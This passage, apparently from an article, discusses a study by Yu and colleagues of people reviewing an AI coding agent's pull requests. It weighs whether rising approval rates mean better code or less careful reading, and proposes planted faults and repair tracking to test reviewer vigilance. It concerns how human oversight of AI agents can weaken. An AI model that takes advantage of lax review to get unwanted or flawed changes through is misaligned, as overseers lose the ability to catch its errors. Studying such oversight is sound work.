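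Their stronger evidence is that approvals increased much more with a reviewer's experience than with the date. If better code were the whole explanation, someone who began reviewing in June should have approved work about as often as someone who started in January. However, experience could also teach reviewers which faults matter, or how to give the agent clearer instructions.

Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests were probably waiting in a longer queue, since the records include when a review arrived but not how long the person spent reading.

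If each review counts only as an approval or not, the entropy ceiling rises from 0.85 bits to 0.98, because 42% is closer to an even split than 28%. This doesn't settle the question either, because the ceiling would rise whether the reviews conveyed more about what the projects wanted or the reviewers approved more code without reading it.

A project could plant known faults in a few pull requests and count how many its reviewers catch as they gain experience. It could also track how often approved code later needs repair. If approvals rose while later repairs became rarer, better code would probably be the reason. But repairs mostly reflect execution errors. To detect a specification gap, the project would also have to count changes that worked as written but that somebody later removed because nobody had wanted them.
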